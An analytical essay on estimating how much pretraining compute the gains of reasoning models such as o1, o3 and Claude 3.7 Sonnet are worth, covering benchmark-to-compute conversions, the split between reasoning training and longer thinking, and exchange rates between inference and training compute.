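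The last figure is hardly independent of Altman's 10,000, though it looks like support for it. In the same Tokyo talk, Altman used competitive programming as his example of fast progress and said that o3 was the 175th best competitive programmer in the world. If contests like these were among the benchmarks he had in mind, the conversion only restates his evidence in different units.

### The calibration is partly circular

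Greenblatt bases his estimate that s is around 1 partly on the o-series. He observes that o1-preview, o1 and o3 are each about one SD better than the previous model on Codeforces, and that the pattern is similar on the AIME. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and he thinks it plausible that o1 used about ten times as much as o1-preview, which would fit one SD per order of magnitude of compute.

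That is reasonable evidence for his purpose, but it can't be used to measure the jump to o1 and o3, because the gains on Codeforces would then appear on both sides of the calculation. Greenblatt also explicitly means effective compute spent on reinforcement learning for programming and mathematics problems, whereas the multiplier is supposed to be in pretraining compute. The o-series comparison doesn't show how many SDs of improvement would come from more pretraining compute.

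His comparison of GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 avoids both problems. He converted their percentiles on human exams into SDs and took the difference. GPT-4 scored 0.5 SDs higher on the reading and mathematics sections of the SAT (for US university entrance), 1.2 higher on the LSAT (for law school) and 1.9 higher on AP Calculus. He takes about 1 SD as the typical gain from a 10- to 30-fold increase in effective compute, or 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude. That puts s between 0.67 and 1.0, below the 1.2 in his rule, so the multipliers are higher.

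He also considers two analogies that point the other way. In people, one SD of brain size goes with about 0.3 SDs of IQ. An SD of brain size is about 12%, so a tenfold larger brain is 20 SDs larger, which corresponds to 6 SDs of IQ. Other assumptions about how brain size relates to training compute give lower figures, and he settles on 2 to 6. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind trained by having it play against itself, improved by perhaps 1.9 SDs of human players while its training time less than tripled. This suggests 2 to 4 SDs per order of magnitude. Greenblatt warns that comparing points within one training run can make progress look too fast, and that the figure might be nearer 1 if the program couldn't search ahead during a game.

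| SDs per order of magnitude | Basis | GPT-4o to o1 | GPT-4o to o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, if 1.5 orders of magnitude | 4,800 | 1.4 million |
| 1.0 | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, if 1 order of magnitude | 280 | 13,000 |
| 1.2 | Greenblatt's rule | 110 | 2,600 |
| 3 | AlphaGo Zero, middle of the range | 7 | 23 |
| 6 | Brain size and IQ, top of the range | 2.6 | 5 |

The first two rows are the most relevant because only they come from pretraining a language model, and their estimates for o1 differ by a factor of 17. Differences between exams widen the range further. If AP Calculus is the best guide to a technical subject, s could be as high as 1.9 and o1's multiplier as low as 20. If the SAT is the best guide, s could be as low as 0.33 and the multiplier would be around 20 million. There is no good reason to expect programming contests to behave like any particular one of these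 exams.

Redwood Research also offers a simpler rule, in which ten times the effective compute improves a model's rank among professionals 20-fold. It applies only within roughly the top quarter of people, which includes o1 and o3 but not GPT-4o. About 11% of contestants are ahead of o1 and 0.2% are ahead of o3, a 55-fold improvement in rank, so the step between them is equivalent to 22 times the effective compute. The SD rule gives 24, which supports the arithmetic but not the underlying guess about progress, because Greenblatt chose both rules to describe that same guess.

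The rule also doesn't match o1 on speed and number of copies. Both are supposed to rise along with quality, but o1 was slower than GPT-4o and, by the prices Willison lists, cost six times as much per token. OpenAI got some of o1's quality by giving up speed and copies, so the SDs alone overstate its progress in effective compute as Greenblatt uses the term.

### Codeforces contestants as a yardstick

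OpenAI measured the percentiles against active Codeforces participants, people who choose to enter programming contests and keep entering them. The paper puts o3 at the 99.8th percentile and among the top 200 active participants, which implies a total of about 100,000. On that basis, o1 ranks around 11,000th and GPT-4o around 89,000th.

Altman described OpenAI's first reasoning model as roughly the millionth best competitive programmer, and The Decoder takes this model to be o1. That rank is impossible among 100,000 people, so he was evidently counting some other group. He may have meant an earlier model, or he may have been counting everyone who has ever tried the site.

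The result depends heavily on which group of people is ranked. If 900,000 occasional programmers were added to the ranking, all of them worse at contests than GPT-4o, GPT-4o would rise from the 11th percentile to the 91st, and o1 from the 89th to the 98.9th. The gap between the two models would shrink from 2.45 SDs to 0.94. At 1.2 SDs per order of magnitude, o1's multiplier would fall from 110 to 6, and o3's from 2,600 to about 70. It is extreme to assume that all the added programmers are worse than GPT-4o, but a ranking of all programmers would certainly include many people who are weak at contests.

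Greenblatt acknowledges that SDs within a field may depend on the field's size, and that he takes some of his from exams with a much broader range of candidates. He doesn't think this matters much compared with his other sources of error. That may be true of a rough forecast across many professions, but here the choice of population can change the multiplier by more than a factor of ten.

Contest ratings also don't follow a bell curve. If they did, every SD would equal the same number of rating points. Instead, an SD equals about 290 points between GPT-4o and o1-preview, about 450 between o1-preview and o1, and about 640 between o1 and o3. The step from o1 to o3 is therefore larger than the step from GPT-4o to o1 in rating points (1,051 against 865), but much smaller in SDs (1.65 against 2.45). If o1's multiplier is 110 and compute follows rating points instead of SDs, o3's multiplier is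 34,000, not 2,600. Rating points are arguably the more natural scale, since they correspond to the odds of one contestant beating another. But Greenblatt's rule is in SDs, and he gives no equivalent for rating points.

The gap between two models also depends on the choice of contests. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 leads the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, by 510 points in Division 1 rounds but by only 209 in combined Division 1 and 2 rounds. OpenAI's 12 contests included both kinds. If the gap between GPT-4o and o1 varied by the same proportion, a multiplier of 110 from Division 1 rounds could be about 7 from combined rounds.

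o3's percentile also reflects an unusual amount of effort. For each problem, OpenAI generated 1,162 programs, ranked them with a learned scoring function and submitted up to ten. By OpenAI's own count of the correct programs, o3 solved 11 of its 73 successful problems in this way that ten randomly chosen programs would have failed more often than not. On one of these, only 6 of the 1,162 programs were correct. On the other hand, OpenAI held back o3's advantage in speed by giving it the median score of the people who had solved the same problem with the same number of failed attempts.

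## Separating the gain from training and the gain from longer thinking

A multiplier for o1 combines the gain from reasoning training with the gain from the trained model writing far more tokens per problem than GPT-4o did. A developer pays for training once, but pays for tokens every time someone uses the model.

### One model, many multipliers

The table converts OpenAI's scores at different inference budgets into pretraining compute. The slope comes from GPT-4.5, on the assumption that it used ten times GPT-4o's compute. "64 votes" means the cons@64 score. The multipliers are not published estimates.

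| Model and budget | AIME 2024 | Multiplier | GPQA Diamond | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one sample | 9.3% | 1 | 50.6% | 1 |
| GPT-4o, 64 votes | 13.4% | 1.7 | 56.1% | 1.9 |
| o1-preview, one sample | 44.6% | 15 | 73.3% | 19 |
| o1-preview, 64 votes | 56.7% | 30 | 78.3% | 43 |
| o1, one sample | 74.4% | 85 | 77.3% | 36 |
| o1, 64 votes | 83.3% | 175 | 78.0% | 41 |
| o1, 1,000 samples re-ranked | 93% | 640 | no score | |

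On the AIME, o1's multiplier is 85, 175 or 640, although its pretraining and reasoning training are the same in all three rows. If GPT-4.5 used only five times GPT-4o's compute, the multipliers are 22, 37 and 92. The 640 figure is the least certain, because one more correct answer out of 30 would raise it to about 1,600 and one fewer would lower it to about 370. OpenAI also had to train the function that ranked the 1,000 samples, so the increase from 175 to 640 isn't due only to more tokens.

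The GPQA multiplier for single-sample o1 is 36 here, rather than the earlier 25, because this table uses GPT-4o's pass@1 score of 50.6% as the baseline. The earlier calculation used 53.6%, the GPT-4o score that OpenAI published with GPT-4.5.

Voting over 64 answers improves GPT-4o's score only about as much as doubling its pretraining compute would. A different slope gives a similar estimate. Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* finds that GPQA scores rise by around 12 points per tenfold increase in compute among models above 10²⁴ FLOP. At that rate, GPT-4o's 5.5-point gain from voting equals the gain from 2.9 times the compute, while o1's single-sample lead of 26.7 points over GPT-4o equals the gain from about 170 times.

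Giving both models 64 votes is fairer than giving them to o1 alone. The multiplier on the AIME is then 100, close to the single-sample figure of 85, because voting raises the log-odds of both models by similar amounts (0.41 for GPT-4o and 0.54 for o1). On GPQA, the multiplier falls from 36 to 21, because voting helps GPT-4o but barely helps o1.

Programming scores also depend on the budget. OpenAI entered o1-ioi, its programming version of o1, in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a six-problem contest for school students. With 50 submissions per problem, the model scored 213 points when a selection method chose the submissions, and would have averaged 156 with random choices. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362 without any selection method, which was above the gold-medal threshold.

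ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, concluded from its tests of o1 that there is no objective way to report a single score for a system with a variable compute budget. Epoch AI checked whether developers had used majority voting for their headline GPQA scores without disclosing it, and found no significant difference between those scores and its own runs. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported 85.7% and Epoch AI measured 84.5%, with a standard error of 2.2 points. But this check was very unlikely to detect voting by a model like o1, because 64 votes raise o1's GPQA score by only 0.7 points.

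### GPT-4o with more tokens

If o1's advantage came only from writing more, GPT-4o should catch up once it writes as much. The difference in length can be modest. *System 2 thinking in OpenAI's o1-preview model* (2024) gives token counts for a 19-question Dutch school-leaving exam in mathematics. o1-preview used 53,971 output tokens and scored 76 out of 76, while GPT-4o used 16,071 and scored 66. About 41,000 of o1-preview's tokens were hidden reasoning, and its visible answers were slightly shorter than GPT-4o's.

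GPT-4o could have answered each exam question about three times with the number of tokens o1-preview used. Answering each question 64 times would have taken 19 times as many tokens as o1-preview used. This ratio is presumably smaller on the AIME, where the problems are harder and o1's chains of thought are longer, but 64 votes still give GPT-4o a generous token budget.

The Decoder reports that in 2024 Epoch AI tested whether extra tokens alone could explain o1-preview's lead over GPT-4o on GPQA. Epoch AI gave GPT-4o more tokens through majority voting and through revision, in which the model reworks its earlier answer. This improved GPT-4o's results slightly, but even with a million tokens the model scored far below o1-preview. The gap remained after accounting for o1-preview's higher price per token. Epoch AI extrapolated that GPT-4o would still be more than 10 percentage points behind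 with $1,000 of output tokens.

On OpenAI's scores, o1-preview's 73.3% corresponds to 19 times GPT-4o's pretraining compute. If voting or revision could raise GPT-4o to 63.3%, ten points lower, that would correspond to 4.7 times, and the remaining factor of about 4 would have to come from something else. Epoch AI suggested reinforcement learning and better search methods, and said better training data could also have contributed.

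The experiment rules out the idea that o1-preview is just GPT-4o with more votes or revisions. It doesn't show how much o1-preview's score depends on its long chains of thought, or whether GPT-4o could do better by using the tokens some other way.

Voting in particular makes poor use of extra tokens. If GPT-4o gives one wrong answer more often than the right one, more votes make that wrong answer more likely to win. As the number of samples grows, the score settles at the share of questions on which the right answer is the most common one. A right answer that appears in a tenth of the samples, behind a more common wrong one, helps only if there is another way to identify it.

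In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues measured how much GPT-4o would gain from a perfect checker, which picks a right answer whenever the model produces one. They ran GPT-4o five times on each GPQA question and counted the question as solved if any answer was right. Its score rose from 48.1% to 74.2%, close to the 76.7% that o1 averaged with single answers. They suggest that a model trained to pick the best of GPT-4o's answers could bring its score close to those of the best reasoning models on this test.

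That result is weaker than it looks, because GPQA has only four options per question. Five random guesses include the right answer about 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵), so a model that guessed at random would slightly outscore GPT-4o if a perfect checker picked from its guesses.

Their other tests are more informative because guessing rarely works on them. In one, the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy every condition in a long list. GPT-4o averaged 13.0% and reached 35.1% with the best of five attempts, far below o1's average of 88.9%. They also gave GPT-4o up to 256 attempts at two other kinds of problem. On the 2025 AIME, its best-of-n accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts. On finding the shortest route through a set of points, its best-of-n accuracy rose from 42% to 95% for easy problems, nearly matching o1, but improved little for hard ones.

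A perfect checker needs the answer key, so these are upper limits on what selecting among GPT-4o's answers can achieve. But some tests come with a partial checker. Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few worked examples of a hidden rule, so a program meant to implement the rule can be tested on them. Redwood Research used these examples to score 50% with GPT-4o. For each puzzle, GPT-4o wrote about 5,000 programs. It then made about 3,000 attempts to repair the 12 most promising, after seeing what each had produced on the examples. Redwood chose three to submit by majority vote among the programs that got the examples right.

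ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives GPT-4o's ordinary score as 5%. Going from 5% to 50% is a gain of 2.9 in log-odds, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 from voting on GPQA and the AIME. The 2.9 figure is rough because the two ARC-AGI scores come from different sets of puzzles and Redwood Research's carefully written prompts account for some of the gain. Still, drawing 8,000 samples and testing them improved GPT-4o's results far more than a simple vote did.

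A model can improve its results by checking its own answers, even without worked examples. Balachandran and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhao and others in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a non-reasoning model, sampled many answers and verified them itself. It outperformed o1-preview, and self-verification kept improving the results after majority voting had levelled off. Epoch AI's experiment therefore does not establish a general limit on what a non-reasoning model can do with more tokens.

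### Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off and on

Running one trained model with and without long thinking separates the two gains more cleanly. Users can't turn off o1's thinking, but they can with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI compared Claude 3.7 in both modes with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The split relies on assuming that Claude 3.7 is Claude 3.5 plus some reasoning training. Epoch AI considers this plausible because Anthropic calls Claude 3.7 with extended thinking off an "upgraded version" of Claude 3.5. If so, the gain from training is the improvement from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 with thinking off, and the gain from longer thinking is the further improvement from turning thinking on.

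The gain from longer thinking is the multiplier with thinking divided by the multiplier without it. If Claude 3.7 had a multiplier of 3 without thinking and 9 with it, thinking would contribute a factor of 9/3 = 3, the same as training. Epoch AI did this calculation for three thinking budgets and found that training and thinking contributed roughly equally. With thinking on, the model wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens. Larger budgets tended to give larger total multipliers, so a budget larger than those tested would probably have given thinking a bigger share.

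The estimate for thinking is more reliable than the one for training. Both of its scores come from the same model, so any error in Claude 3.5's training compute cancels out. That error doesn't cancel in the estimate for training, which also counts as reasoning training any improvement Anthropic may have made to the data or ordinary tuning in the four months between the two releases. Epoch AI also had to fit a compute curve for Claude, and an error in its slope would change both multipliers, though not their relative shares.

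### Ord's objection

Even with thinking off, Claude 3.7 writes two to three times as much as Claude 3.5, so some of the gain that Epoch AI attributes to training could come from longer answers. Epoch AI lists this as an uncertainty but doesn't correct for it.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI, made the correction with the same data. He plotted Claude 3.7's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, using a logarithmic scale for the tokens, and drew a straight line through the points. He measured how far Claude 3.5 fell below that line at its own token count. That distance is the gain from training when answer length is held fixed, and the rest of the gain comes from longer answers.

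| Test | Gain at equal length, points | Gain from more tokens, points | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5's. Ord concludes that most of the benefit comes from extra inference, which costs money each time the model answers a question. He points out that if Claude 3.7 started from something better than Claude 3.5, the true gain from reasoning training at equal answer length would be even smaller.

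Much of Ord's disagreement with Epoch AI is about how to classify the longer answers that Claude 3.7 writes with thinking off. On MATH level 5, a gain of 28 points over a thirtyfold increase in tokens is about 19 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, writing two to three times as much would add 6 to 9 points. Including the 6 points from training at equal length, switching to Claude 3.7 without thinking would gain 12 to 15 of the 34 points, or 35% to 44%, which is fairly close to Epoch AI's half. Ord attributes more than half of the gain from that switch to longer answers.

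His method has weaknesses too. Claude 3.7 always wrote more than Claude 3.5, so he had to extend the line below the shortest answers he had data for. A straight line also can't hold for scores near 0% or 100%. If Claude 3.5 had scored 10% on the Mock AIME, for instance, Ord's figures would imply a rise to 14% at equal length and 59% with long thinking. The rise to 14% is 8% of the total gain in percentage points but 15% in log-odds. Ord acknowledges this problem and says that with any S-shaped curve he could fit, the gain at equal length is still much smaller than the gain from longer thinking.

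If the Claude shares applied to o1's logarithmic gain, the effect of Ord's correction would depend on the test. On GPQA, where Epoch AI's multiplier is 9, an even split gives a factor of 3 for training and 3 for thinking, while Ord's share gives about 2.3 and 4. The difference is well within the uncertainty about the 9 itself. On the AIME, where the multiplier is 85, an even split gives about 9 for each, while Ord's Mock AIME share gives 1.4 for training and 59 for thinking. With his correction, reasoning training would therefore contribute very little in mathematics at a fixed length.

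Ord is right to correct for length, and his figures better answer a question about efficiency at equal tokens, but they come from one pair of models made by one company. Outsiders can't repeat the exercise for o1, because OpenAI's plot of accuracy against thinking compute has no numbers on its compute axis. Ord argues in an earlier essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), that we can learn little from the straight line on that plot about how well o1 thinks, because sampling a model many times and keeping the best answer often gives a similar line between about 20% and 80% accuracy. He guesses that o1 does better than repeated sampling, but finds little in OpenAI's published numbers to confirm it.

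### Training makes long thinking useful

The gain from training and the gain from longer thinking depend on each other, although both splits treat them as separate parts that add up to the total. Claude 3.7 gained 28 points on MATH level 5 by writing more, and it could do so because Anthropic had trained it to use a long chain of thought. Claude 3.5 would probably have gained much less from the same number of tokens.

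Suppose the extra tokens alone would have added 3 points. If we add training first, as Ord does, training accounts for 6 of the 34 points and tokens for 28. If we add tokens first, they account for 3 points and training for 31. The share due to tokens is 82% in the first case and 9% in the second, although the starting and final scores are the same. The order matters because 25 of the points require both training and tokens.

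Epoch AI's experiment with GPT-4o and Ord's calculation are compatible because they concern different models. Epoch AI found that extra tokens gave a small benefit to a model without reasoning training, while Ord calculated a large benefit for a model with it. Some of the points gained require both reasoning training and longer thinking. No measurement can determine how to divide those points between the two changes, because the division depends on which change is counted first.

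Training also directly affects how long a model thinks. Balachandran and colleagues note that DeepSeek's researchers saw chains of thought grow significantly during reinforcement learning. Part of what the model learns is to keep working, so a developer doesn't choose the length separately from the training. Holding length fixed therefore removes one of the training's main effects.

A trained model can sometimes use more tokens than it does by default. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024), which tests models mainly on medical questions, found that prompts could make o1-preview reason for much longer, and that its accuracy improved meaningfully when they did.

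Longer chains don't always help, though. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) found that prompting three openly available reasoning models, QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and LIMO, to keep revising their answers had limited benefit. Sampling several solutions in parallel worked better. The paper's method, Shortest Majority Vote, considers solution length when counting votes, and beat ordinary majority voting by a wide margin for QwQ and R1.

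Comparisons between models also suggest that longer thinking alone doesn't explain the gain. On the 2025 AIME, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 scored within 3 points of each other, but R1 used at least five times as many tokens. Balachandran and colleagues also found that an unusually long answer from a given model can be a sign that it is struggling. Reasoning training seems to help when the model uses the extra tokens to check a step or try another approach, but a model can also produce thousands of tokens without doing either.

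Which compute-equivalent gain to use depends on the purpose of the estimate. The total gain measures how far performance moved, because GPT-4o would have needed the full multiplier to match o1's score. To measure how much the model improved without longer answers, the right figure is the gain at equal length. The Claude data suggest that this gain is far smaller in mathematics, but hardly anyone would choose to run o1 with answers as short as GPT-4o's.

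### o3's two budgets on ARC-AGI

The December 2024 preview of o3 shows how much a very large compute budget can add. ARC Prize tested it on 100 ARC-AGI puzzles kept off the public internet, using two settings that OpenAI chose.

| Setting | Samples per puzzle | Tokens for 100 puzzles | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low compute | 6 | 33.5 million | 75.7% |
| High compute | 1,024 | 5.7 billion | 87.5% |

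The high setting used about 172 times as much compute and added 11.8 points, or 0.8 units of log-odds. Dividing the tokens by the number of puzzles and samples gives about 56,000 tokens per sample at both settings. The extra compute therefore went into more attempts of about the same length, so the comparison does not measure the benefit of a longer chain of thought.

Even o3's "low compute" setting used many tokens, since six samples of that length come to about 335,000 tokens per puzzle. GPT-4o used fewer than 900 tokens per question on the Dutch exam. ARC Prize's GPT-4o score of 5% is 4.1 units of log-odds below o3's low-compute score, but that difference mixes the effects of training with those of a large token budget. Converting the difference into pretraining compute isn't practical, because GPT-3 scored zero on the test and GPT-4 close to zero, which leaves almost nothing to fit a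 curve to.

The gain from o1 to o3 on this test is just as hard to split between training and longer thinking. According to Forethought, OpenAI never tested the two models at the same cost. The low setting of o3 used more than 10 times as much inference compute as the low setting of o1, and the high setting used more than 1,000 times as much. The chart shows o1 scoring between 25% and 32%. Ord thinks o3 probably does better at a given cost, but he considers the evidence weak because the models' budgets don't overlap.

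Dollar costs are an unreliable substitute for compute. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded a cost of $6,677 for the low-compute run on a separate set of 400 public puzzles. ARC Prize now lists the same run at $66,772 because it recalculated the costs using the prices of other OpenAI models. For the 100 puzzles in the table above, ARC Prize now gives $26 per puzzle at the low setting and $4,560 at the high one.

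OpenAI had also trained the previewed o3 on 75% of ARC-AGI's public training puzzles. When ARC Prize published the scores, it had not tested a version without that training, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much the puzzles had contributed. This training affects the comparisons with GPT-4o and o1, but it matters less for the 11.8-point difference between the two settings, because both used the same trained model.

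## Exchange rates between thinking time and training compute

Longer thinking and a larger training run can both raise a model's score, so a developer can sometimes use one in place of the other. Researchers define the exchange rate between them as how many times more inference compute a model needs to match one with ten times its training compute. Measured rates run from about 5 to 100, and each applies only to one kind of task and one way of thinking for longer, which makes it hard to convert o1's thinking into pretraining compute.

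### Poker

The most extreme figure comes from Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on o1. As a doctoral student, he helped build Libratus, the poker program that beat top professionals in 2017. VentureBeat quotes him as saying that 20 seconds of thinking in a hand improved the program as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. He initially thought the result was a bug. In three years of work, he had scaled up his models 100-fold.

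Brown's remark doesn't give a complete exchange rate, because it leaves out how long the program thought before it was given 20 seconds. If it had answered in a hundredth of a second, 20 seconds would be 2,000 times as long. The increase in training compute is also ambiguous. A neural network with 100,000 times the parameters and 100,000 times the training data would take 10 billion times the compute to train, but Brown probably meant a single factor of 100,000.

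In poker, "thinking" meant something different again, namely solving the rest of a hand while playing it. Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that Libratus computed a "blueprint" strategy in advance from a simplified version of the game. The blueprint was detailed for the early rounds of a hand but only approximate for the later ones, which can go in many more ways. When play reached a later round, Libratus built a finer model of the rest of that hand and solved it. To put the same detail in the blueprint, Brown and Sandholm would have had to add it for every hand that could arise.

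A language model can't treat a mathematics problem this way. A poker program can calculate from the rules exactly what each line of play would win or lose, whereas a language model usually has to judge for itself whether a step is right. Brown gives another reason in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program that plays against itself converges on a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, but there is no such guarantee in mathematics. In their notes to the interview, the hosts equate one unit of thinking with 1,000 to 10,000 times more model size, but they cite no measurement.

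Brown doubts that thinking helps every model or every task. He expects that reasoning methods would have done almost nothing for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, because a model needs some basic ability before extra thought is useful. A model without web access also can't work out someone's date of birth by thinking longer.

### Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured the effects of both training compute and thinking time in Hex, a two-player game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He used AlphaZero, in which a neural network learns by playing against itself and looks ahead through a tree of possible moves. The number of nodes in the tree sets the amount of thinking. Jones trained about 200 networks with 64-node trees and saved 2,800 versions of them at different stages of training. He then tested some of the 9×9-board versions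 with trees of 1 to 512 nodes and compared their ratings.

With ten times as much training compute, a player needed only about a fifteenth as much search to reach the same playing strength. Ten times as much search reduced the training needed by a factor of about 7. Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training, and was surprised that it could replace training so easily. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

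At Jones's rate, matching Brown's factor of 100,000 would take 15⁵, or about 760,000, times as much search. Jones tested only a 512-fold range of search, equivalent to about 200 times the training compute. Extra training can also replace search only down to one node, the least the program can search.

In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) repeated and extended the experiment for Epoch AI and found that the exchange rate changes with playing strength. Among weak players, replacing 10 times the training took about 40 times the search. Among strong players, replacing 40 times the training took 13 times the search, because larger networks alone could not get within 500 rating points of perfect play. Near perfect play, training and search could no longer replace each other, and the program needed a set amount of both.

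### Language models before o1

Villalobos and Atkinson also offered three rules of thumb for language models. On most language tasks that don't depend on specific facts, using 10 to 100 times the inference compute should reduce the training compute needed by a factor of ten. On tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning or that split into easier parts, 100 to 1,000 times the inference compute should reduce it by a factor of 100. Where a program can check answers with little compute, 100,000 to a million times the inference compute might reduce it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

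The last rule relies on results from AlphaCode, DeepMind's program-writing system. When AlphaCode could submit any number of programs, more samples kept helping. When it could submit only ten, the gains levelled off, and extra samples could replace at most a factor of ten in training compute, which took 28 times the inference compute. Villalobos and Atkinson have little confidence in the unlimited case because they extended the trend over twice the range of the data. On an easier set of mathematics problems, more samples eventually stopped helping.

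They could not calculate an exchange rate for chain of thought, the technique closest to o1's. At the time, a model either used it or did not, so they had no series of budgets to fit a curve to.

A year later, just before o1-preview came out, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared thinking with pretraining directly in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*. They gave PaLM 2-S*, a Google language model, 500 competition problems from the MATH test. They had tuned one version to revise its own answers and trained a separate model to score each step of a solution. The comparison model had about 14 times as many parameters as PaLM 2-S*, was trained on the same amount of text, and answered each question once.

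For a fair comparison, both sides had to use the same total compute over their lifetimes. If the larger model has M times the parameters, the smaller one can use k times its usual inference compute, where

k = M + 3(M − 1)/R

and R is the number of tokens the model will generate in use divided by the number it was trained on. The 3 appears because training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating one. With M = 14, a lightly used model (R = 0.16) can spend 258 times as much on each question. A heavily used one (R = 22) can spend only 16 times as much, because the saving on training has to cover many more answers.

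On easy questions, the smaller model often did better even with only 16 times the inference compute, which is close to a one-for-one exchange. On harder questions, the larger model usually did better under heavy use, and on the hardest ones extra thinking time helped very little. Snell and colleagues concluded that inference compute and pretraining compute are not exchangeable one for one.

Snell and colleagues' set-up favoured the smaller model in two ways. Developers with 14 times the compute would normally use some of it to train on more text, which should produce a stronger large model than the one in the comparison. Snell and colleagues also made 2,048 attempts at each question to sort the questions by difficulty and choose the best method for each level, but they did not count the compute those attempts used.

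### Measurements since o1

Later results with small models look much more favourable to thinking time. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that small models with a well-chosen search method beat far larger ones on MATH and AIME problems, using 100 to 1,000 times less compute for pretraining and inference combined. But some of the small models had already received reasoning training, so thinking time doesn't explain the whole reduction in compute.

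The best recent figure for ordinary use comes from *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026). Ruiloba Portilla wrote it during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to limit large training runs. He sorted published test results by each model's training compute and the number of tokens it used. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, the best models trained with around 10²⁵ FLOP needed about 111,000 tokens for the test, while those trained with around 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. He describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but these counts differ by a factor of 14, which is about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

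That factor is in tokens, and a smaller model uses less compute per token. If the models with a tenth of the training compute had about a third of the parameters, they used only 4.5 times the inference compute. The training figures are mostly outside estimates, and the two groups contain models of different ages, so the true rate could easily be two or three times higher or lower. Ruiloba Portilla also found that scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens in every period he examined.

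OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b allow a cleaner comparison because they came out on the same day. The larger model took about 9 times the training compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much from extra tokens as the smaller model did. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained at least as much as the larger one, so no single exchange rate fits even these two models.

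The table converts the rates into the same form.

| Setting | Extra inference that replaces 10 times the training | Training that 10 times the inference replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Hex (Jones) | 15 times | 7 times |
| Hex, weak play (Villalobos and Atkinson) | 40 times | 4 times |
| Hex, strong play (Villalobos and Atkinson) | 5 times | 28 times |
| Most language tasks (Villalobos and Atkinson) | 10 to 100 times | 3 to 10 times |
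| Programming, ten submissions (Villalobos and Atkinson) | 28 times | 5 times |
| GPQA Diamond, in tokens (Ruiloba Portilla) | 14 times | 7 times |

Ord uses the same range of 3 to 10 for language models in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. The range fits GPT-4o poorly. It implies that 64 votes should be worth 8 to 64 times the pretraining compute, but on OpenAI's scores they were worth less than 2 times. Unlike voting, AlphaCode's filter and Hex's tree search both separate better attempts from worse ones. The range fits reasoning models better. If longer thinking accounts for half of o1's logarithmic gain on GPQA, using 10 to 20 times the tokens was worth about 3 times the pretraining compute, which is at the low end of the range.

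The only available exchange rate for o1 compares thinking time with reinforcement learning, not pretraining. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes how Ord estimated it from OpenAI's two AIME plots. A 100-fold increase in thinking time raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. The slope for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, so the full rise from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI doubts this figure because the plots have few points and no numbers on their compute axes. It also cites a later, much smaller experiment in which a better training method more than doubled the slope for reinforcement learning.

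### When the larger model is cheaper to run

A non-reasoning model large enough to match o1 would have cost more to train, but it might have been cheaper to use.

Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so compute per token grows with the model's size. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) found that the compute-optimal model size grows with the square root of training compute. A compute-optimal model trained with 10 times the compute therefore has √10 ≈ 3.2 times the parameters and needs 3.2 times the compute per token, while 100 times the training compute raises compute per token 10 times.

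A reasoning model of GPT-4o's size costs the same per token as GPT-4o but uses more tokens. If it generates k times as many, the larger model is cheaper per answer when its pretraining compute is less than k² times GPT-4o's. The break-even multiplier is 100 for 10 times the tokens and 400 for 20 times.

| Estimate | Multiplier | Larger model's cost per answer, relative to GPT-4o | Cheaper than a reasoning model using 10 to 20 times the tokens? |
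|---|---|---|---|
| o1, GPQA (Epoch AI) | 9 | 3 | Yes |
| o1, AIME, from GPT-4.5's slope | 85 | 9 | Yes, but only just at 10 times |
| o3, AIME, from GPT-4.5's slope | 530 | 23 | No |
| Altman's GPT-6 | 10,000 | 100 | No |

The last two rows may be biased against the larger model, because o3 could use far more than 20 times as many tokens as GPT-4o. At 100 times as many, the break-even multiplier would be 10,000.

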